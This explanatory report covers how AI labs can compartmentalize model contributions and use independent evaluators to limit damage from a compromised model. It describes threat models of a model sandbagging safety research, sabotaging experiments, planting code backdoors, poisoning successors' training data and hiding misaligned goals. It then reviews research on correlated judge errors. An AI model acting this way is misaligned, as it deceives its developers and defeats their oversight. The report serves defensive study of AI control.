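# Compartmentalizing AI contributions to limit the damage from a compromised model

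## What can a compromised model damage, and what is a compartment?

Compartmentalizing AI contributions means arranging research and engineering work in advance so that any one AI model can affect only a limited part of it. The leading AI laboratories now use models to write code, prepare training data, test other models and help with safety research. If a laboratory loses trust in one of those models, it also has to work out which of its results it can still trust. That depends a good deal on the choices it made, before anyone had reason to doubt the model, about which model did what, who checked the work, and what others built on it.

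A *compromised model* is one whose work can no longer be trusted because it is misaligned (it pursues goals its developers did not intend), someone tampered with it, or it makes systematic errors.

The amount of work at stake has grown quickly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its own estimate in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August and did none of it fully autonomously, according to a Reuters story that KSL ran as *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026). "Leading" means doing most of a task while a person gives high-level instructions and supervises. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that the share was under 1% in February. Anthropic sampled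 about 15,000 tasks from internal records, had Claude investigate how people and AI carried them out, and had a separate Claude model grade the degree of automation, so the estimate depends partly on Claude's own judgment.

The share is higher for code. Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to the company's amended filing for its stock market listing, which the financial site 金融界 summarized in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026).

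### Three ways to lose trust in a model

Much of the vocabulary for hidden goals comes from Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026 on Claude Opus 4.6, which was then the company's most capable model and, according to its company-wide *Risk Report* (2026), the main one its own staff used. Anthropic distinguishes two cases. A model with *coherent* misaligned goals would pursue them across many kinds of ordinary work and take opportunities to avoid discovery. A model with *context-dependent* misalignment would take on a dangerous goal only in a narrow set of situations, and would neither act on it nor hide it elsewhere. Coherent misalignment makes it harder to sort good work from bad afterwards, because the model can choose where to err. Even a large number of correct results is therefore little evidence that a particular important result is correct.

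With tampering, a person makes that choice. An attacker might slip poisoned examples into the training data or plant a backdoor, a behavior that stays dormant until a trigger unknown to the developer appears. Anthropic's report sets aside threats that center on human malice, so it covers tampering only in passing. Anthropic writes that it cannot definitively rule out deliberate sabotage of training. It also concedes that its limited view of how governments use its models makes planted backdoors harder to catch, though it had seen no successful attack of that kind.

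Systematic error involves no intention. Anthropic counts "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations" among the threats it considers. For example, a model that misreads a certain file format will misread it in every project that uses the format. The damage can be as large as anything a hostile model could do. But the model isn't aiming the mistake at important results or hiding it from reviewers, so new tests on the same kind of input will tend to expose it, and the laboratory can then limit its suspicion to tasks of that kind.

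When a laboratory first discovers a problem, it may not know whether a model caused it on purpose. A bug that reverses the outcome of an experiment, for example, looks much the same either way.

### How the damage spreads

Anthropic's report sets out eight pathways by which a model's misaligned actions could help bring about a later catastrophe. Four of them involve research and development inside the company. In the table below, "sandbagging" means deliberately performing below one's ability. The middle columns show how much protection Anthropic thinks comes from the model's apparent lack of inclination to do such things, and how much from monitoring and related safeguards. The last column, taken from *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), gives the verdict of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, on the claim that the pathway adds little catastrophic risk.

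| Pathway | Actions it would take | Protection from lack of inclination | Protection from monitoring | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging on safety research | Many, simple | Strong | Weak | Mostly agrees |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Few, complex | Moderate | Moderate | Agrees |
| Code backdoors that help later models | Few, complex | Moderate | Moderate | Agrees |
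| Poisoning the training data of later models | Moderate in number and complexity | Strong | Moderate | Mostly agrees |

The most obvious way for a compromised model to do damage is through code. It could insert a damaging bug into research software, or a security hole that later models would easily find but people would miss. Anthropic notes that security-relevant code is reviewed much more consistently than code for early-stage research, so the experiment scripts that scientific conclusions depend on are less protected.

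Laboratories also use models to write and edit the data on which they train other models. A model that wanted to pass on a goal this way would need enough poisoned material to shift its successor's behavior, yet little enough, and subtle enough, that nobody went looking. Anthropic thought this difficult, partly because the poisoned examples would have to compete with a mass of ordinary ones. Its automatic filters covered much of the training data but not all, and the company did not consider filters and spot checks sufficient to exclude the risk. (Whether traits can pass to a successor through data that looks harmless is a separate experimental question.)

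Developers use evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, to decide what to release and which safeguards to rely on. Models run and score some of these tests, including some of Anthropic's. Tampering with a few well-chosen experiments could reverse a conclusion. Anthropic also describes a slower process, in which small misrepresentations compound until the company places unwarranted trust in some safeguard, which the model later exploits.

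Hypotheses and interpretations are harder to protect. A model can propose unpromising experiments, or give a false explanation on a point where researchers usually accept its judgment. Anthropic expects monitoring to be less effective here than elsewhere. One likely reason is that a bad line of code stays in the repository, where somebody may find it later, while an experiment that researchers skipped on a model's advice leaves at most a few sentences in a chat log.

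A developer trains successor models on data that an earlier model wrote, runs them on code it contributed to, and evaluates them with tests it helped build, so a compromise in the earlier model can still have effects after the developer retires that model.

Anthropic rated the overall risk of catastrophic outcomes from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions as "very low but not negligible". METR, which read an unredacted version of the report, agreed with the rating but found significant weaknesses in the reasoning. It was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. It was more confident in the rating because the model had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported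 in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*.

These ratings concern catastrophe, not how much ordinary research a laboratory would have to throw away after losing trust in a model. That amount could be large even if no catastrophe were likely.

In February, Anthropic wrote that people still took part in and reviewed every critical part of its research workflow, so selective sandbagging was unlikely to more than quadruple the time needed for a given experiment or safeguard. It called this a weak protection and expected it to weaken further. Six months later, the share of work that Claude led had risen from under 1% to 26%.

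The company also counted on being able to reverse most of the harm from targeted sabotage if it caught the problem reasonably soon, because even a few detected attempts would lead its staff to search for the rest. Such a search is limited by how well the staff know what the model accessed or changed.

### A flawed script and five papers

Suppose a model writes a script that scores other models' answers for honesty, and the script wrongly counts any answer that breaks off partway as honest. Five later papers rely on the script. Two report its scores, one trains a new model on the answers it marked as honest, and two build on the findings of the others without running the script.

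A model's *reach* is the share of all results that it produced, evaluated or influenced through earlier results. If the laboratory has forty results, including the script, the model wrote one of them, or 2.5%. Its reach is six of the forty, or 15%, and two of those six belong to teams that may not know about the script.

The laboratory's next step depends on what it no longer trusts. If only the script is at fault, it can correct the script, recompute the scores, retrain one model and see which findings change. If it no longer trusts the model that wrote the script, it has to check everything else the model did for those papers. If the model also drafted the training code and suggested which comparisons to report, correcting the script would resolve little of the doubt about the findings.

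A *compartment* is a part of the work that a given model can influence only through defined and checked outputs. In this example, the model could write only the scoring script, and only a table of scores would leave the compartment. Before it left, a person would score two hundred of the answers by hand and compare the results. This check might well find the fault. If it didn't, the wrong scores would still reach all five papers, because a compartment cannot stop an error that is in a permitted output and passes the check. But the laboratory would know that the damage had spread only through the scores, so it could replace them, redo the work that depended on them, and keep the training code and the other thirty-four results.

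A second model might have reviewed the script and approved it. How reliable that approval is depends partly on *lineage*. Two models share a lineage if they descend from the same base model or if one trained on the other's outputs. In either case, they may miss the same problems.

Unrelated models can also fail at the same time because of a *common cause*, which is something they share, such as a specification, a dataset or a tool. Here the common cause is the script. Even if the five teams had used five unrelated models, all five papers would have the same fault, and adding a sixth model would not have helped.

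### Detecting bad work, outvoting it and discarding less

People recommend using several models for at least three purposes, which they often conflate. The first is to detect bad work, preferably before anyone uses it. The second is to outvote wrong answers, which works without anyone knowing which model was at fault. The third is to limit how much work the laboratory must discard or redo once it has lost trust in a model, whether or not anyone noticed a fault when the work was done.

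A design can serve one of these aims and harm another. Suppose three models, A, B and C, each do the same ninety tasks, and the laboratory accepts the majority answer. B and C can overrule a bad answer from A, and each disagreement is a warning, but A has a reach of 100%. If the laboratory stops trusting A, it can recount without A's votes and keep every result on which B and C agreed, but it loses those where they disagreed and A's vote decided.

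If each model instead does thirty tasks alone, and no task feeds into another, then a compromised A can damage its own thirty results but not the other sixty. However, no other model can outvote A on those thirty tasks or reveal the compromise by disagreeing with it.

Evaluation presents the same conflict. A laboratory may catch more mistakes by sending all its work to its best evaluator than by using several weaker ones. But if that one model is compromised, it could affect every result the laboratory accepts.

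Tight compartments can also make detection harder. Anthropic thought informal monitoring by its researchers was especially effective against targeted sabotage, because in the most crucial uses they could see the model's tool calls and outputs as it worked. A checker who receives only a finished table of scores can't see these. Compartments can also hide diffuse sandbagging, where each poor piece of work looks ordinary and only the overall rate is suspicious. A laboratory that spreads its tasks over many models has fewer examples from each on which to judge that rate. Laboratories can partly avoid these problems by restricting what passes to the next stage of the work while giving human reviewers access to the full record of how the model produced it.

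## Does a different evaluator catch what the first model got wrong?

The model that produces a piece of work, such as the flawed script, is the *generator*, and the model that judges it is the *evaluator*. Giving these jobs to different models is the simplest kind of separation, but it limits damage only if the evaluator catches the generator's mistakes. If both make the same mistake, the faulty work is approved, and people may then check it less closely than they would unreviewed work.

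### Why a model is a poor judge of its own work

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own output more favorably than it deserves. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found it even in questions with a definite answer. They showed twelve models pieces of code and asked, test by test, whether the code would pass. Among the tests the code failed, they counted how often each judge wrongly passed it. Dividing a judge's rate of wrongful passes on its own code by its average rate on code from unrelated models gives a ratio, where 1 means no self-preference. The ratio was about 20 for GPT-5, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and close to 1 or below it for several other judges.

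GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge of code in the group, with 97% of its verdicts right. A laboratory that chose its evaluator by overall accuracy would have picked GPT-5 and might never have noticed which work it wrongly passed. Judges also tended to favor other models from their own family, which matters to laboratories that use one model to judge another from the same family.

Such results have two possible explanations. A judge might recognize its own style and favor it, or whatever led it to write a bug might also keep it from seeing the bug later. To separate the two, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, reran four earlier experiments in which a judge compared its own inferior answer with a better one from another model. They then kept the question and the better answer but replaced the judge's answer with an equally inferior one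 from a third model, so the judge had no answer of its own to favor.

Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. On multiple-choice knowledge questions, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answer 35.5% of the time and other models' wrong answers almost exactly as often. Some larger models still had a real bias toward their own answers. Qwen2.5 72B chose its own wrong answer 62% of the time, about 19 percentage points more often than it chose another model's.

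Pombal and colleagues checked whether GPT-5's failures were harder to judge. They sorted the code by how often all twelve judges got it right, and GPT-5's ratio stayed between about 7 and 15 in three of the four difficulty bands and was zero in the easiest. General difficulty is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the problems may still be hard for GPT-5 in particular. GPT-5 got them wrong itself, and the substitution experiment suggests that models are bad at judging answers to problems they got wrong, whoever wrote the answers.

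Models aren't consistently biased toward their own work. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 judges and found that eight favored their own work, nine marked it down, and three showed no measurable bias either way. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that models shared a preference for model-written text but had no detectable extra preference for their own.

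Almost any other model would do as the evaluator if the main problem were that models favor their own output. But if the main problem is blind spots, another model helps only to the extent that it doesn't share them.

### How alike are the mistakes of different models?

Comparing two models' mistakes is harder than it sounds, because accurate models agree most of the time simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this with a measure they call CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement:

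CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from the probabilities it assigns. Chance agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their errors were unrelated and spread evenly over the wrong options. For example, if two models are each right on 90% of four-option questions, unrelated errors would leave both right 81% of the time and both choosing the same wrong option about 0.3% of the time, so chance agreement is 81.3%. If their observed agreement is 90%, CAPA is (0.900 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. Zero means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Unlike some older measures, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as disagreement.

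Goel and colleagues put 8,707 questions to 39 models, once as multiple choice and once as open questions. Nine judge models marked the open answers right or wrong without an answer key. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's true accuracy and its similarity to each judge. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. Part of this is legitimate, since good judges resemble other good models, which deserve higher marks. But the relationship remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5 7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

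Less encouragingly, the same paper found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model's mistakes with those of models from other developers in its group. Harder questions accounted for little of this trend. The evidence is correlational and comes from multiple-choice tests, so it may not apply to judgments about, say, the design of an experiment.

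Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion from over 350 models and a simpler measure: when two models are both wrong, how often do they give the same wrong answer? On one public leaderboard, Helm, where each question has three wrong options, random guessing among those options would produce a match a third of the time. The average pair matched 60% of the time. On a larger leaderboard run by Hugging Face the figures were 42% and about 13%. (Random guessing is a generous baseline. A question with one tempting wrong option would draw even unrelated people to it.)

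Models from the same company shared more errors, as did models built on the same architecture, but pairs of accurate models shared more errors even when they had different developers and architectures. Two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. A model used this way passes any wrong answer that matches its own, which inflates the scores of weaker models, and especially those of related models. It also underrates models more accurate than itself, because it marks their correct answers wrong when its own answer is wrong.

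### How much does a second model expose?

*False agreement* occurs when two models accept the same false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express its rate as a function of the two models' error rates and their *error correlation*, which measures how much more or less often they err on the same items than they would by chance.

The derivation takes only a few steps. Consider only claims that are false. Let E₁ equal 1 when the first model wrongly accepts a claim and 0 when it rejects it, and define E₂ in the same way for the second model. The averages of E₁ and E₂ are the error rates p₁ and p₂. The product E₁E₂ equals 1 only when both models accept the claim, so its average is the rate of false agreement, FA. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which here is FA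 − p₁p₂. Their correlation ρ is this covariance divided by both standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a quantity that equals 1 with probability p, and otherwise 0, is √(p(1−p)). Rearranging gives:

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁))√(p₂(1−p₂))

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce. The second is the overlap that comes from shared weaknesses.

Suppose one model wrongly accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% of them. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.25 between the written verdicts of pairs of models. With that correlation, the second term adds 0.25 × 0.300 × 0.218, or about 1.6%, so both models accept 2.1% of false claims. The table shows the result for 1,000 false claims, of which the better model accepts 50.

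| Error correlation | False claims both accept | Better model's errors that the other exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 5 | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| 0.25 | 21 | 29 of 50 (57%) |
| 0.50 | 38 | 12 of 50 (25%) |
| 0.69 (the maximum here) | 50 | 0 of 50 |

A correlation of 0.25 more than quadruples the number of errors that slip past both models. "Expose" means only that the models disagree, so somebody still has to find out which of them is right. The formula also leaves out false alarms. A useless evaluator that rejected everything would have an error rate of zero on false claims.

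### Does it help to choose a model from another family?

Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open-weight models from five families (Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Qwen and GPT-J), ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. Each model judged the same claims from five datasets, which gave 498 combinations of a dataset and a pair of models. They recorded the models' yes-or-no answers and also used *probes*, simple classifiers trained to tell from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. The comparison between families relies on the probes.

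With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families rather than the same family lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only slightly, from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another kind, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35 and false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. False agreement varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%.

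Two of the five families contained only one model each, so those two models could appear only in cross-family pairs. They were also less accurate than average. When the researchers left them out, same-family and cross-family pairs no longer differed in accuracy, and a smaller drop in correlation remained. The reduction in false agreement was still at most one percentage point, and it disappeared when they compared only models of similar size.

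The formula explains why so little changed. The models in this experiment wrongly accepted about a fifth of the false claims, and at that rate two models will often accept the same false claim by chance. Roughly half of the false agreement came from the first term, p₁p₂, which changing the model family does not affect. Accuracy affects both terms. Using probes instead of the models' answers cut false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%, and almost all of the gain came from better accuracy, since the correlation was no lower. Picking the least correlated pair could even raise false agreement. On one dataset of simple factual statements, that pair had a false agreement of 4.9%, against 0.6% for the best pair, because the models that differed most were also weak.

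It is less clear how far this applies to better evaluators, because the share of false agreement that comes from shared weaknesses depends on the error rates. At error rates of 10% and 5%, shared weaknesses already account for about three quarters of it. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would then cut false agreement from 2.9% to 2.2%. Improving the weaker model until it also erred on only 5% would cut it slightly more, to 2.0%. Some of that gain might be lost, because more accurate models tend to share more errors, as Goel and Kim found. But even if the correlation rose to 0.5, false agreement would be 2.6%, still below where it started. Accuracy therefore remains the better guide for choosing an evaluator, though a difference in family matters more among strong evaluators than the headline result suggests.

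The experiment also differs from a working review in that the models judged fixed claims rather than each other's work, and answered without reasoning first. Gorbett and colleagues suspect that errors may correlate more when models judge each other's work. The paper's practical advice is to measure accuracy and shared error on material like what the evaluator will see, rather than assume that models from different families err independently.

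Model family is only a rough guide to lineage. Pombal and colleagues note that most models are probably related to some degree, because developers train them on similar data or on other models' outputs.

### What can a laboratory check without knowing the right answers?

Measuring false agreement with the formula requires a set of claims known to be false, but in research, the claims that most need checking are often those for which nobody has the answer yet. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial way around this. Their method presents each model separately with two statements of which exactly one must be true, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both statements, they must share an error, and this can be established without knowing which statement is true.

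The share of pairs in which both models accept both statements is a guaranteed minimum for false agreement, which the researchers call the *consistency floor*. In their illustration, two models judge 100 pairs, each with one true and one false statement, and both accept the false statement in ten of them. In six of those ten, both also accept the true statement, so the test certifies those six as false agreement. In the other four, both reject the true statement. Because those answers are consistent, they can't be distinguished from agreement on the truth without knowing the correct answers.

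The test therefore cannot certify that two models are right when they agree, or put a useful upper limit on how often they are wrong together. It also works least well on the models a laboratory would most like to use, because a model that rarely contradicts itself leaves almost nothing for the test to find, even if it shares many errors with another model.

At first the test caught 71 to 98% of the false agreement between written answers, but largely because the models said "yes" too readily. When the researchers changed how they read the models' answers to remove that bias, the test caught 30 to 78%, depending on the dataset. The test also requires carefully constructed opposing statements, because if both happen to be true, it will report a shared error where there is none.

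The researchers ranked the remaining agreed claims by the confidence of the less confident probe. With one kind of probe, 23% of the least confident tenth were false, compared with 10% of agreed claims overall. A laboratory with access to a model's internals could use such a ranking to decide which claims its staff should check first. It would still find only some of the shared errors, because the models are confidently wrong about others.

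### How many votes is a panel worth?

If one additional evaluator exposes only part of the errors, an obvious response is to add more. The *effective number of votes* is the number of fully independent judges that would carry as much information as a given panel. For k judges with an average error correlation φ, it is:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The formula comes from survey statistics. If a single judge's error has variance v, the average over n independent judges has variance v/n. If the errors of every pair of judges have correlation φ, the average over k judges has variance (v/k)(1 + (k − 1)φ). Setting the two variances equal and solving for n gives the formula. As k grows, n rises toward a limit of 1/φ. With a correlation of 0.39, a thousand judges are equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones.

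Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. 100 people had already labeled each sentence pair, and their majority answer was treated as correct. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. The first five judges accounted for 90% of that total.

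Unanimous verdicts were much weaker evidence than they seemed. All nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong in about one of every 5,000 unanimous verdicts. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation between them. Kohli also tried more sophisticated ways of combining the votes, but weighting each judge by its measured accuracy raised the panel's accuracy only from 72.0% to 72.2%. Independent judges would have reached about 94%.

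Whether models came from the same family again made little difference. The correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different families. Each of the three most closely correlated pairs combined models from different families, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel to 1.9 effective votes.

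Some of these "errors" may come from models as a group reading ambiguous sentences differently from people. That can't be the whole explanation, because the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on items where at least 80% of the human annotators agreed. Kohli estimates that ten people judging the same kinds of items would be worth between four and six votes.

A panel at Amazon did better, although its members were hardly more independent. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) used models from seven families, with three differently worded prompts each, to check whether product descriptions supported facts such as a laptop stand's color. The 21 configurations had an average error correlation of 0.36, making them equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, yet their majority vote did better than any single configuration. The table compares the two panels.

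| Panel and task | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs (MNLI) | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli, sentence pairs (SNLI) | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Kohli, choosing the likelier explanation | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Kohli, choosing the better of two answers | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Scarinci and colleagues, product facts | 2.6 | about 95% | 92.1% |

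In Kohli's tests, the best judge matched the panel on one task and beat it on the other three. The effective number of votes evidently isn't enough to predict whether a panel will beat its best member. That also depends on how much better the best judge is and whether the others tend to be right where it is wrong.

The Amazon result probably overstates the panel's lead somewhat. Human experts ruled only on the 11% of cases where the panel disagreed with the label that the data generator had assigned. In the rest, the agreed label was treated as correct, so a single judge that dissented was automatically counted as wrong. An expert who audited 400 of these agreed cases overturned 12, which suggests that the distortion is small, though the panel's lead is only about three points. The expert overturned none of the 100 audited cases in which the judges had been unanimous, a far better record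 than that of Kohli's panel on a more ambiguous task.

The Amazon data also show that rewording the prompt for the same model is a poor substitute for asking another model. Each family supplied only one model, so the "within a family" correlation of 0.53 is for one model under different prompts. The correlation between different models was 0.34. Three models with one prompt each reached an average accuracy of 91.8%, while one model with three prompts reached 89.9%.

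More recent studies also found that judges share errors. The ten open-weight judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were worth only 3.5 independent judges, and they still shared errors when they differed in family, prompt style or training run. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialized decision models and found that the two kinds of judge still made correlated errors.

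*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that replacing some of the most accurate judges in a panel with judges ranked 15th to 32nd made the panel more accurate, because the strong judges it lost had largely duplicated one another. The advice to put accuracy first still makes sense when there are only two evaluators, because a weak one leaves many errors for the other to catch alone. In a large panel, the others can outvote a weak member when it is wrong, and its vote may still change the outcome on questions that the strong members all miss.

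### Can one model do both jobs after all?

People who build AI products are often less worried about using one model as both generator and evaluator. hamel.dev's *Can I use the same model for both the main task* (2025), part of a guide to evaluating AI systems, says this is usually fine because judging is a different task from generating, especially when the judge answers a narrow yes-or-no question. It advises developers to focus on how well the judge's verdicts match human ones on labeled examples set aside for the purpose, measuring separately how often the judge passes good work and how often it rejects bad work. If the match is poor, they can try another model, but adding a new supplier by default may not be worth the trouble.

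Checking a judge against human labels measures its error rate directly, while choosing a judge from a different developer only suggests that its errors will differ from the first model's. The research on model families and panels of judges gives little reason to prefer an untested judge from another developer to one with a measured error rate.

But the labeled examples have to include the model's own mistakes. GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts on code, yet it passed its own failures at about 20 times the rate it passed those of unrelated models. A test set made up mostly of other models' work could miss this. A laboratory that wants one model to both produce and evaluate work should therefore test it on its own failed work and report that result separately. The test also needs many failures. If two evaluators falsely agree on 2.1% of false claims, a set of 200 such claims will contain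 about four shared errors, too few for a precise estimate. The method also depends on people being able to tell good work from bad, which is easier for a customer service reply than for a new result in alignment research.

A separate evaluator also helps if a laboratory later loses trust in the model that produced the work, a benefit these accuracy figures don't measure. If that model also approved the work, the laboratory loses both the work and the evidence for it. Verdicts from a different evaluator would remain as evidence about which results to keep. This evidence is imperfect, because an evaluator whose errors correlate at 0.25 may have missed over 40% of what it should have caught, but the laboratory can start with the recorded disagreements instead of rechecking everything.

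## Do independently written versions fail independently?

A laboratory can have several models do the same work separately and compare the results, instead of asking a second model to judge the first one's work. Software engineers have tried this since the late 1970s, when Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed *N-version programming*. They took the idea from hardware, where duplicate components keep a system running after one wears out. But every copy of a program contains the same mistakes, so they proposed writing the program several times. *N-version design* extends this to any kind of work, with several separately produced solutions to one specification being compared or put to a vote.

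The method has four steps:

1. Someone writes a specification of what the program must do. It also names the comparison points, which are the results that every version must report.
2. Separate teams each write a version without talking to one another.
3. All the versions run on the same input, and a small program called the voter collects their results at each comparison point.
4. The voter passes on the majority's answer, or raises an alarm if there is no majority.

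If three versions each fail on 1% of inputs, independently of one another, a majority vote among them can go wrong only when at least two fail on the same input. This happens with probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. In theory, the vote would be over thirty times more reliable than any single version.

### Twenty-seven students and a million tests

That calculation depends on the versions failing independently, which researchers had mostly taken for granted in earlier experiments. Knight and Leveson tested this statistically in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write the same program, part of a hypothetical anti-missile system. The program took up to 100 radar points, checked them against 15 conditions (for example, whether certain points fit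 inside a circle of a given radius) and decided whether to launch an interceptor.

The students worked from a specification whose ambiguities an earlier experiment had helped remove. They could not discuss the project with one another. If a student's question exposed a general flaw in the specification, the researchers sent the answer to everyone. Each finished program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not remove the same mistakes from every program.

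Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Independent failures would have produced about 127 inputs on which at least two programs failed, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a Shape of Code blog post on the experiment and its recent successor.

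About half of the faults involved more than one program, and all the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analyzed occurred at both universities. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. Others checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero but forgot to test for 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson thought that none of the shared faults came from the specification. One explanation they considered is that compilers and tests catch unusual mistakes but miss common ones.

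Voting still helped. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report in *Modelling software design diversity* that groups of three programs from the experiment were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. But the groups varied a good deal, and some were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown why failures might coincide even if the teams never communicate. Imagine all the programs that teams might write for a given specification. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of those programs that fail on it, which is a measure of how difficult the input is. Now pick two programs at random. On a particular input, each fails with probability θ(x) regardless of the other, so both fail with probability θ(x)².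 Averaging over all inputs gives:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the average failure rate, so the first term is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The second term is the variance of difficulty across inputs, which is zero if every input is equally hard and positive otherwise. One program's failure is evidence that the input is hard, which makes the other program more likely to fail too. The formula for false agreement between two evaluators has the same form, and Eckhardt and Lee's argument gives one reason the error correlation in that formula is usually positive.

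How much voting helps therefore depends on how concentrated the difficulty is. In each row of this table, a single program fails on 1% of inputs on average, and never on the easy ones.

| Share of inputs that are hard | Share of programs that fail on a hard input | Inputs on which a vote of three fails |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.28% |
| 2% | 50% | 1% |
| 1.25% | 80% | 1.12% |

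Voting doesn't help in the third row. In the last row it makes the results worse, because most programs are wrong on the hard inputs and outvote the ones that are right. Adding more programs would make the results even worse.

Eckhardt and Lee worked through a milder case, using a distribution of difficulty that they thought plausible but had no data to confirm. Voting among five versions cut the failure rate about a hundredfold. If the versions had failed independently, voting would have cut it more than a hundred-thousandfold.

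Their model assumes that all the teams work in the same way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered *forced diversity*, in which the teams have to work differently, for example in different programming languages or with different testing methods. Inputs that are hard under method A may be easy under method B, so each method has its own difficulty function:

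P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

With two development methods, A and B, the variance becomes a covariance, which can be negative. Suppose half of A's programs fail on a certain 2% of inputs, and half of B's fail on a different 2%. A program from A and one from B would never fail together, whereas independent failures would coincide on 0.01% of inputs. Littlewood and Miller showed that doing better than independence is possible in theory, and that diverse methods lower the chance of simultaneous failure. However, they found no simple rule for how best to distribute the diversity when three versions vote.

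A developer cannot use either model to calculate how reliable a particular set of programs is, because estimating θ for each input would take a large number of separately written programs. The developer also cannot assume that two versions that each fail once in a thousand inputs will fail together only once in a million, so someone has to test the pair. According to Littlewood and colleagues, 99% confidence that a system fails at most once in a thousand uses requires about 4,600 tests without a failure, and a target ten times stricter requires ten times as many. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software requires.

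### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI coding agents, forty years after the original experiment. A coding agent is a language model with software that lets it write and run code. The researchers used 23 models in five agent systems, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and asked each model for one version in Pascal, one in Python and one in Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed all 200 entry tests. Twelve of the others produced no program in the required form, five crashed and four gave a wrong answer.

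| | 1986, students | 2026, coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in the main test | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
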